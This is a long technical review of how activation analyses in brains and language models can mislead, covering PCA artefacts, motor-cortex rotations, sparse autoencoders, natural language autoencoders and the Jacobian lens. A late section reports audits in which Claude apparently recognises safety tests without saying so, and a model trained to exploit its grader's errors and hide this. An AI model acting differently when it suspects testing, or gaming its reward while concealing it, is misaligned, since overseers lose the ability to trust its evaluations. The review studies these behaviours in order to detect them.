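The steps $\xi_t$ of the random walk are independent and average zero, and we choose units so that their mean squared length is 1. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out what PCA does to such a walk when it has far more dimensions than steps.

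In that many dimensions, two independent steps are almost perpendicular, so their dot product is close to zero. Two states $x_s$ and $x_t$ have their first $\min(s,t)$ steps in common and nothing else, which gives

$$x_s \cdot x_t \approx \min(s,t)$$

The PCA plot of a path depends only on these dot products. As they are the same for every random walk, every random walk gives the same plot. For a walk of $n$ steps, the position along component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, and that component holds a fraction

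$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

of the variance. The first component therefore holds 61% and the second 15%, or 76% together, although the walk has no preferred direction at all. Plotting one component against another gives a Lissajous curve, the figure that a point draws when it oscillates at one frequency horizontally and at another vertically. For the first two components the curve is a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. On a plot, the walk seems to head one way, reach a turning point and come back, and it would be easy to mistake this for two stages of processing.

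Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and got almost exactly these curves. The result holds for steps drawn from any distribution with zero mean and finite covariance, provided they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. If the steps also have a constant drift, the first component follows the drift and the others behave as before. They were interested in plots of a network's weights during training, and found that for ResNet-50, an image classifier, the variance was spread over the components much as in a random walk with drift.

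They also added a pull toward a fixed point at the origin:

$$x_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the pull. In a few dimensions, such a process keeps returning to the fixed point. In very many dimensions, it wanders at a distance of about $1/\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}$ step lengths from the fixed point without ever returning to it. With $\alpha = 0.01$, this distance is about 7 step lengths, which a free random walk takes about 50 steps to reach. So on a PCA plot of 64 states, it would be hard to tell a weak attractor from no attractor.

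### Oscillations from smooth data

The problem extends beyond random walks. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2024) describes Shinn's (2023) finding that PCA produces oscillating components from data that are merely smooth, or that consist of the same brief signal shifted in time. For example, if 100 neurons each fire in one short burst at different times, the principal components rise and fall like waves even though no neuron oscillates.

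In smooth data, the correlation between two moments depends mostly on how far apart they are. Correlation matrices with this structure have eigenvectors that are close to sine waves, so PCA produces wave-shaped components, with the slowest waves first because they explain the most variance. PCA on photographs gives wave patterns for the same reason. Dyer and Kording conclude that many different underlying processes could produce any one result of this kind.

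PCA can still be useful if something outside the plot determines what its axes mean. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, cite both warnings but still use PCA. They trained small transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt, varying the number of training tasks from one to unlimited. This problem has two known ideal solutions: one memorises the training tasks, and the other, ridge regression, also works on new tasks. Carroll and colleagues ran PCA on the models' outputs over the course of training and only then marked the two ideal solutions on the plot. The trajectories of models trained on an intermediate number of tasks bent toward ridge regression before turning toward the memorising solution. These models' error on unfamiliar tasks, which doesn't depend on PCA, also fell and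 then rose. A random walk would produce a bend too, but it wouldn't explain why the bend points at a separately computed solution or why it depends on the number of tasks.

### The dispute over rotations in motor cortex

Neuroscientists have argued about this kind of artefact for more than a decade. In 2012 Churchland and colleagues reported that when a monkey reaches, the state of its motor cortex rotates in the same direction whichever way the arm goes. They took this as evidence that motor cortex is a dynamical system, in which preparation sets a starting state and fixed rules carry the activity forward. The older view is that the neurons represent quantities such as direction and speed.

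Churchland and colleagues found the rotations with a method called jPCA. Pandarinath, Gilja and colleagues (2015), in *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements*, describe how it works. The researchers average each neuron's activity over repeated trials, keep the first six principal components, and fit

$$\dot{X} = M_{\text{skew}} X$$

where $X$ is the six-dimensional state and $\dot{X}$ its rate of change. The matrix $M_{\text{skew}}$ must equal minus its own transpose, a restriction that allows only rotation. They then plot the plane in which the fitted rotation is strongest. A method that can fit nothing but rotation might find some in any complicated data, so Churchland and colleagues ran three shuffle controls.

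Pandarinath and colleagues repeated the analysis, including the controls, on two people with ALS (a disease that destroys motor neurons) who moved a cursor to one of eight targets. The main plane captured 61% of the variance for one participant and 27% for the other, compared with an average of 28% in the monkeys. The first control inverted each electrode's responses in a random half of the conditions, which kept each response as complex as before but broke the relations between electrodes. The second inverted the responses in all conditions, and the third joined the movement activity from one condition to the preparatory activity from another. After the first control, rotation explained much less of the change in state, which suggested that the rotation was not an artefact of jPCA.

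Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalysed Churchland's data on 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. They sorted the neurons by when their activity peaked and saw a wave of activity pass through the population in roughly the same order for every reach. Such an order is enough to produce a rotation. For example, if one neuron's activity follows a sine and another's follows a cosine, plotting one against the other gives a circle.

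Lebedev and colleagues simulated 218 neurons that had nothing in common with motor cortex. Each neuron had a single bump of activity, of random height, slightly later than the previous neuron's. At first jPCA returned noise, because it subtracts each neuron's average across conditions, and little was left when the timing was the same in every condition. Circular trajectories appeared when the sequence started later in half of the conditions, but not when all the neurons peaked together, whatever the starting time.

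They also used ordinary regression to turn the recordings into a circle and into a figure of eight. They fitted it on half of the reaches, and it reproduced both shapes on the other half. Neither they nor I found any reason to think that motor cortex computes figures of eight.

 A pattern that holds up on new data can therefore still owe its shape to the analyst.

Lebedev and colleagues conclude that the rotations reveal little or nothing about mechanism. Their simulations show that a rotation is not enough to establish a dynamical system, since direct connections, a common input or successive stages of processing could produce a sequence of peaks. But a dynamical system could produce the sequence too, so the simulations don't rule out that motor cortex is one.

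Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, found another problem, this time with the plots themselves. They measured how sharply the path bends in the full 218 dimensions and again after PCA reduced it to two. The reduction sometimes created very sharp bends and sometimes reversed the direction of rotation.

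### Surrogate data

A shuffle can destroy too much to be a fair comparison. If it removes smoothness and correlation along with the rotation, the real data will show more rotation than the shuffled data, even when smoothness and correlation are the only cause of that rotation. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) dealt with this by generating surrogate data, artificial recordings that keep the simple properties of the real ones.

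Researchers can test whether a trajectory pattern is an artefact by comparing the recording with artificial datasets. They treat the recording as a block of numbers indexed by time, neuron and condition, and calculate its means and three sets of covariances: between times, between neurons and between conditions. Many probability distributions have these means and covariances, so they choose the one with maximum entropy, which is the most random. They then draw many artificial datasets from it and analyse each in the same way as the real data. If only 3 in 1,000 artificial datasets show a rotation as strong as the real one, smoothness and correlation are unlikely to explain the real rotation.

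The surrogates are about as smooth as the real recordings, so they contain the artefact that Shinn described, but they lack the specific interactions between neurons, times and conditions that rotational dynamics require. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* applies the test to recordings from people speaking, and describes it as checking whether simpler known features of the data already predict the pattern.

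The motor-cortex structure passed this test. Even Kuzmina and colleagues, who criticise the usual interpretation, report that it was not a by-product of simpler features. But the result depends on the amount of data. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports that rotations that were significant in the full population were no longer significant when the analysis included only as many neurons as there were muscle or movement signals. Failing the test on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that a structure is absent.

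Passing the test doesn't show what causes the rotation either. In a travelling wave, each neuron is active at its own time, which is an interaction between neurons and times, so a wave might also pass. Kuzmina and colleagues also cite a study in which artificial networks produced rotations with or without recurrent connections.

*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure* supports Churchland's view more strongly than the circles do, because the rival explanations predict different results in its test. It compares how many basic patterns are needed to describe the same data across neurons and across conditions. In idealised linear models, responses that reflect outside variables need the fewest patterns across neurons, while responses that come from the population's own dynamics need the fewest across conditions. All the visual cortex recordings needed fewer patterns across neurons,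 and all the motor cortex recordings needed fewer across conditions. Among existing models of motor cortex, only the dynamical ones matched the recordings.

### Rotations across Llama's layers

Applying the motor-cortex studies to transformers is an inference, not a published result, because none of them deals with language models. The inference concerns the three main findings of Fernando and Guitchounts on Llama 3.1 8B: a curved path, rotating units and a tendency to return after a displacement.

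The curved path is the weakest evidence of the three. The random-walk theorem requires far more dimensions than steps, and the average path meets this condition, with 64 states in 4,096 dimensions. Llama's steps grow with depth, so its plot need not be an exact parabola, but random steps would also give a smooth curve with most of the variance in a few components.

The average of 10.74 rotations came from plotting each unit's activation against its own gradient. On such a plot, a point moves right in the upper half, where the gradient is positive and the activation is rising, and left in the lower half, where the gradient is negative and the activation is falling. Any quantity that rises and falls therefore tends to go round clockwise, whatever produced it.

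It is possible to work out how many turns a random walk would make. Suppose that a unit's steps $e_1, e_2, \dots$ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and that the gradient is the usual central difference, the average of the steps before and after each point. The path on the plot then turns clockwise between two successive segments when

$$e_1^2 + e_2^2 > e_1 e_3 + e_0 e_2$$

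This happens with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.85$. Turns in either direction average a quarter of a circle once the two axes are on the same scale, and rescaling the axes doesn't change the long-run total. The net turn per step is therefore

$$(0.854 - 0.146) \times \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.177$$

of a circle. A path of 64 points has 62 such turns, which makes about 11 rotations. (These are negative under the published formula, so Fernando and Guitchounts presumably report the size of the total.)

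A unit that wandered at random would thus make almost exactly the number of rotations that Fernando and Guitchounts observed. The match is probably partly luck, since real steps are neither equal nor independent, but the count is not evidence of periodic orbits. The abrupt changes of direction and loops around several centres that they describe are also consistent with a random walk, and the loops would widen simply because the steps grow with depth.

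Their shuffle control could not have revealed this, because it removes both smoothness and any rotation. The average of about zero suggests that they shuffled activations and gradients in pairs, because shuffled activations with recalculated gradients would still tend to circulate clockwise. If so, the average must be zero for any data, because each order is as likely as its reverse, and reversing a path reverses all its turns. A better control would keep the size of each unit's step at every layer but flip its sign at random, then add up the steps and recalculate the gradient. Rotations well above or below that baseline would need an explanation.

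### States that seem to return

In the teleporting experiment, all the displaced states were identical outside the plotted plane. Later layers therefore received nearly the same input each time and would probably add similar vectors to it. This could make the arrows point the same way across the grid even without an attractor.

A return on a two-dimensional plot may also not be a return in the full space. The displacement can rotate out of the plotted plane, so the plot no longer shows it. Because later steps are longer, a gap of constant size also looks smaller beside them.

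Blocks only add to the residual stream, so a displaced state stays displaced by the same amount unless later layers respond to the displacement and cancel it. This suggests a direct measure. If $h$ is the normal path and $h'$ the displaced one, displace the state at layer $l$ and calculate

$$\frac{\|h'_m - h_m\|}{\|h'_l - h_l\|}$$

at a later layer $m$, using all 4,096 dimensions. A ratio below 1 means that the layers in between really do shrink the displacement. The displacement should be about as large as the difference between two ordinary prompts, and it should leave the rest of the state alone. The same measurement would also settle which layers recover best.

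### A "universal" cosine of −0.4

Noise can also imitate a law. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, recorded two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, as they reasoned step by step about law, science, code and mathematics. One of the measures, called coherence, takes the final-layer state $h_t$ at each token and averages the cosine of the angle between successive displacements:

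$$v_t = h_{t+1} - h_t, \qquad C = \text{average of } \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}$$

The value was between −0.40 and −0.42 in all eight combinations of model and subject. Anderson calls this a universal oscillation and suggests that attention and MLP blocks push the state in opposing directions.

Consider what pure noise would give. Let each state be a fixed point $c$ plus independent noise, $h_t = c + \varepsilon_t$, in 4,096 dimensions with variance 1 in each. Then

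$$v_t \cdot v_{t+1} = (\varepsilon_{t+1} - \varepsilon_t)\cdot(\varepsilon_{t+2} - \varepsilon_{t+1})$$

In the dot product of two consecutive displacements, the only term that doesn't average to zero is $-\|\varepsilon_{t+1}\|^2$, which is about −4,096. Each displacement is the difference of two independent noise vectors, so its squared length is about 8,192. The cosine is therefore about −4,096/8,192, or −0.5. If one state happens to lie far out in some direction, the path moves that way to reach it and then back again.

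If neighbouring states are somewhat alike, the cosine is weaker. For the process with a pull of strength $\alpha$ toward a fixed point, the same calculation gives $-\alpha/2$ once the process has settled:

| Pull $\alpha$ | Correlation between neighbouring states | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random walk) | no settled value | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.40 |
| 1 (independent noise) | 0 | −0.50 |

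Noise with a correlation of only 0.2 between neighbours therefore reproduces the "universal" value. Such noise would also explain why the value is the same everywhere, since the formula depends on neither the subject nor the number of dimensions. Anderson compares the result with zero, the value for a random walk, and reports no baseline from shuffled tokens, independent noise or a model with random weights. Shuffling the tokens of each text would give about −0.5, so only the remaining difference of 0.1 could be due to their order. The proposed cause doesn't fit the measurement well either, because attention and MLP blocks alternate as a single token passes through the layers, whereas coherence compares the finished states of different tokens.

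Another of Anderson's results may come from a limit in the software. The effective dimension (the number of components that hold 95% of the variance) is exactly 501 for mathematics in both models and for law in the smaller one. Anderson also divides this number by a similar count for individual texts, and in four of the eight cases the published ratios imply that the second count was 51. Values one above 500 and 50 suggest that the program stopped there. If so, the finding that mathematics keeps the same dimension at both scales would mean only that both values were above the limit. The low dimension for code, 92 to 115, may be due to dataset size, which Anderson lists as a possible confound. There were only 164 coding problems, and PCA cannot find more components than data points.

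Comparison with a random baseline can also support a finding. Successive steps of a random walk in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so its mean turning angle is about 90 degrees. Pandey and colleagues measured turns of 41 to 48 degrees for reasoning prompts and smaller turns for reworded phrases. They measured these angles in the full space, so projection to fewer dimensions could not have distorted them. Independent random steps would not produce such straight paths, but a constant drift in one direction could.

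## How are features and verbal descriptions read from activations?

Measures such as length and curvature describe how a model's internal state moves, but not what the state contains. To find out, researchers try to split the state into parts they can name, or they train another model to describe it in words.

### Why neurons mix concepts

Researchers can interpret a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for something they have in common, but the result can depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that in BERT, a language model from 2018, a neuron's top sentences from one dataset could suggest a single simple concept, while its top sentences from another dataset suggested a different one. A survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), gives an average of 2.5 distinct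 patterns per neuron across four datasets. It also reports that sentences from different datasets lay in different regions of BERT's activation space. This may explain why the apparent concept changed, because the most extreme sentences along a neuron's axis would then come from a different region for each dataset.

The usual explanation for such mixed neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions and so cannot have a separate neuron for each. Under this hypothesis, each feature is represented by a direction instead, and these directions overlap, so every neuron contributes to many features. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are present at once.

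Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three features. Legal language has the direction $(1, 0)$, French has $(0, 1)$ and cooking has $(0.8, 0.6)$. The first neuron responds to both legal language and cooking, so a researcher would call it the legal neuron or the cooking neuron depending on whether they studied contracts or recipes.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the feature directions from activations alone. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form. An encoder turns an activation $h$ into a code $z$, which has one number per feature, and a decoder turns the code back into an activation:

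$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \alpha\sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the code to zero, and the researcher chooses its strength $\alpha$.

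In the two-neuron layer, suppose that a recipe produces the activation $(1.7, 1.1)$, which is cooking plus a little noise. Here are two codes that could describe it:

| Code (legal, French, cooking) | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Loss, α = 0.1 | Loss, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 2.02) | (1.616, 1.212) | 0.020 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| (1.7, 1.1, 0) | (1.7, 1.1) | 0 | 0.280 | 0.028 |

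The cooking code has the lower loss with the stronger penalty, but with the weaker one, training would favour the code for a legal text in French, which is wrong even though it reconstructs the activation perfectly.

Many recent SAEs, called TopK SAEs, have no penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of the code. Gerasimov and colleagues used a TopK SAE in their main experiments on layer 7 of GPT-2, a small model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Their SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once, and it explained 89% of the variance in the activations.

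### Putting a label on a feature

The loss does not reward directions for being understandable to people, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, so researchers have to interpret the directions afterwards. A person or a language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and proposes a label, such as "recipes". A language model then uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new passages, and the label is scored by how well these predictions match the real activations. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this procedure in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2, and other researchers later applied it to SAE features.

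A high score doesn't show whether a label describes what a feature tracks or something that merely occurs alongside it, a limit that Bills and colleagues acknowledged. For example, "French" and "accented letters" would score about equally well on ordinary French text. To separate them, a researcher would need French typed without accents, or accented text in another language. The BERT result suggests that held-out passages from the same dataset won't reveal this kind of mistake, so the new passages should also come from other sources. Labels can score highly even when the model is untrained, as with SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2.

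### Features that depend on the dictionary

If SAEs found the units a model uses, a larger SAE should contain the same features as a smaller one, perhaps with some extras. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace features the smaller SAE already had. Others improved its performance when added, so the smaller SAE had been missing information.

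Leask and colleagues also trained SAEs on the feature directions of other SAEs. The features of a large SAE were often combinations of features from a smaller one, much as "red triangle" combines "red" and "triangle". So the smaller SAE was incomplete, and the larger one's features were not basic units. They suggest choosing the SAE size that suits the task. That is sensible for a tool, but it means that a feature's presence in an SAE is weak evidence that the model uses it as a unit.

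The features an SAE learns also depend partly on its random starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs that differed only in those weights, using the same activations in the same order. They looked for each feature of one SAE in the other 95, counting a match if the cosine between the two directions was at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Longer training reduced that 10% share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

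The unstable features were active on fewer tokens than the stable ones, and their labels more often described spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction, whereas removing far fewer stable ones damaged it noticeably.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features carry some real information. If several true features lie in the same plane, an SAE can describe that plane with many different sets of directions, and the starting weights may determine which set it learns. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 shared a plane. The SAEs found the first 80 in nearly every run, but the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions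 spanned by one run's unstable features also fitted other runs' unstable features.

This makes the instability less worrying, but the shared region is large. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, its effective dimension is 59–65% of the full space, or at least 450 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A researcher who knows that the region is reproducible still knows little about which features are in it. Stability also doesn't prove that a feature belongs to the model, because a method can make the same mistake every time. SAEs trained with the penalty had almost no unstable features, but they explained only 83% of the variance at a similar sparsity.

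### Results on practical tasks

SAE features could still be useful even if they aren't the model's own units. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on SAE features and compared them with baselines such as logistic regression on the raw activations. The SAE probes performed better on some datasets but worse on average, and adding them to the baseline probes brought no consistent improvement. Simple baselines also achieved results similar to those of SAEs in finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, where SAEs had at first seemed promising.

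Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

These tests start from labelled examples of a known concept, which is where an ordinary probe is strongest. SAEs are attractive mainly because they might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, and comparing probes doesn't measure that. But the harmful-intent result counts against SAEs. If their features matched the model's own concepts, a detector built from them should have worked better on unfamiliar prompts. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, written by the researchers who ran the probing study, says that more ambitious work on SAEs remains reasonable, but that this is no reason to think current SAEs are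 good.

### Describing an activation in English

An SAE can describe an activation only as a weighted list of dictionary entries. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with English. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word's vector and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and produces an activation. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Training minimises

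$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\right], \qquad z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)$$

where $h$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is now the text, $AV$ is the verbalizer and $AR$ the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

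$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

This objective doesn't require $z$ to be readable or related to the meaning of $h$. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries of the text that led up to each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries, under instructions to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A further penalty kept the verbalizer close to its initial style. The descriptions thus start from another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues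 acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the words' ordinary meaning.

Five tests checked whether the descriptions were informative, using cases where it was known what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models studied, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A model that read the original text would probably do well on these tests too.

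Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, harder questions about a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For nearly every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the text itself. This is good evidence that the descriptions can reveal information that a model holds but does not report when asked.

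### Invented details and audits

NLA descriptions also contain invented details. For a prompt about a man and a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the descriptions' statements against the input. General themes were correct more often than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, although the reconstructions improved.

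Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false statements by adding a reward for verifiably true ones during a short final stage of training. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

These checks all concern the input text, which anyone can read. An auditor wants to know what the model is doing with that text, and there is usually no known correct answer to compare a description against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses and look for separate evidence.

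Their best case concerns an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one conversation where it replied in Russian, Russian appeared in the descriptions even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne." They suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data. This is strong support because the hypothesis led them to evidence outside the network that the NLA had no part in producing.

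In another case, researchers rigged the model's calculator to return 492 for a sum, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and reused it. An attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output, supported this explanation.

The researchers also edited a description that the NLA produced while Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet. The description indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, a stricter test, did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

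The most prominent audit finding is harder to verify. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether Claude recognises safety tests without mentioning it. They took descriptions at 50 tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of them referred to a test. The rate was 16% for a test of destructive behaviour while coding, in which Claude never voiced any suspicion, 26% for a well-known set of coding problems, and under 1% for real conversations.

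These percentages are fragile because a transcript counts if any one of its 50 descriptions is flagged. If 0.35% of descriptions were false alarms, independently of one another, then $1 - 0.9965^{50}$, or about 16%, of transcripts would be flagged by mistake. The automatic grader agreed with human raters on 97% of a sample of 186 descriptions, but this check is far too imprecise to rule out such an error rate. The low figure for real conversations is some evidence that false alarms are rare, but they may be more common on test prompts, which are more likely to produce descriptions that sound like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the measure only for comparisons.

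Better evidence comes from two experiments that changed the conditions. In the first, pushing the activations in a direction associated with being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations tried, and pushing the other way lowered it. In the second, rewriting prompts to seem more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though some of the differences were within the noise. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that tracked artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would behave the same way. This is a fair objection to the second experiment, but it has less force against the first because that direction came from two matched prompts, only one of which told the model it was being tested. However, the first experiment shows only that an NLA can detect the idea of a test when researchers add it to the activations.

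Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an auditing game, in which an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in the system that graded it, and to conceal this. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the motive in 12–15% of runs, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools. SAEs did not reliably help, although they might have been expected to do well in a test of discovery.

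The researchers built the NLA from the misaligned model itself, so, as they point out, its weights already held some knowledge of the documents that described the motive. Some of its mentions of the motive might therefore have come from the verbalizer's weights instead of the activation. Giving the same verbalizer activations from a normal Haiku 3.5 would test this.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists words instead of writing sentences. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to the state at layer $l$ affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

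$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Unlike the Jacobian of a single layer, this one covers all the remaining layers together. To read a state, they multiply it by $J_l$ and then apply the model's own final step, which scores every possible token:

$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l))$$

The words at the top of the list are those the state tends to make the model produce, now or later. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy an unrelated sentence while silently working out $3^2 - 2$. The lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones. An older method, the logit lens, omits $J_l$ and works less well in early layers.

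The J-lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*) addresses the noise. Some tokens contribute very noisy gradients to the J-lens's average, so J++ groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It also filters out spurious words and adopts a change to the gradient calculation from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that J++ reveals intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than the J-lens, but they present the work as preliminary.

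Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much the lens directions affect the model's answers. They split the model's representation of a concept into a part made of at most 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item. Swapping only the lens part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the remainder. Some of this difference is due to the method, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on words.

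### Reconstruction and truth

A good reconstruction shows that a description carries enough information for the reconstructor to identify the activation, at least approximately, but the description can still be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four recent kinds of SAE on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four SAEs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

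Šekrst and Geld make the corresponding argument for sentences. Suppose a description says that the state is active on apologetic words such as "sorry" and that its purpose is to help the model break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the second could be false without making the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true statements usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the effect was noisy, and they tested only statements about the input text, not statements about what the model was doing.

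A description with an FVE of 0.9 could still omit what matters most. If 6–7% of the variance in a concept's representation can largely determine what a model reports, all of it could fall within the 10% that the description misses. Better reconstruction may even make descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing found that as training continued, reconstruction kept improving but descriptions became less informative about the period of a book and the steps in a maths problem. Poor reconstruction also doesn't show that a description is false, since a short, accurate description may leave a lot out.

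A true account of why a model did something should help people predict what it would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues that tested how well several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, help predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the methods did better than reading the transcript alone.

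## Would the finding appear in a network without the mechanism?

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Their analysis found a cluster of several active voxels (the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain) inside the salmon's brain cavity, as Discover Magazine reported.

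False positives arise because the analysis tests every voxel, and a typical scan has about 130,000. If each test has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, pure noise produces about 130 voxels that look active. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, a voxel would need a p-value below $0.05/130{,}000$, or about 0.0000004, to count as active.

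*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem, in a form that is harder to fix. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and even causal abstraction (covered in a later section) can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

### Sentiment in a random network

Méloux and colleagues ran 300 texts from IMDb film reviews through a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. They averaged each text's token vectors at each layer. Several principal components of these averages correlated with the sentiment labels at $p < 0.05$, and a simple probe predicted the labels of held-out texts better than chance.

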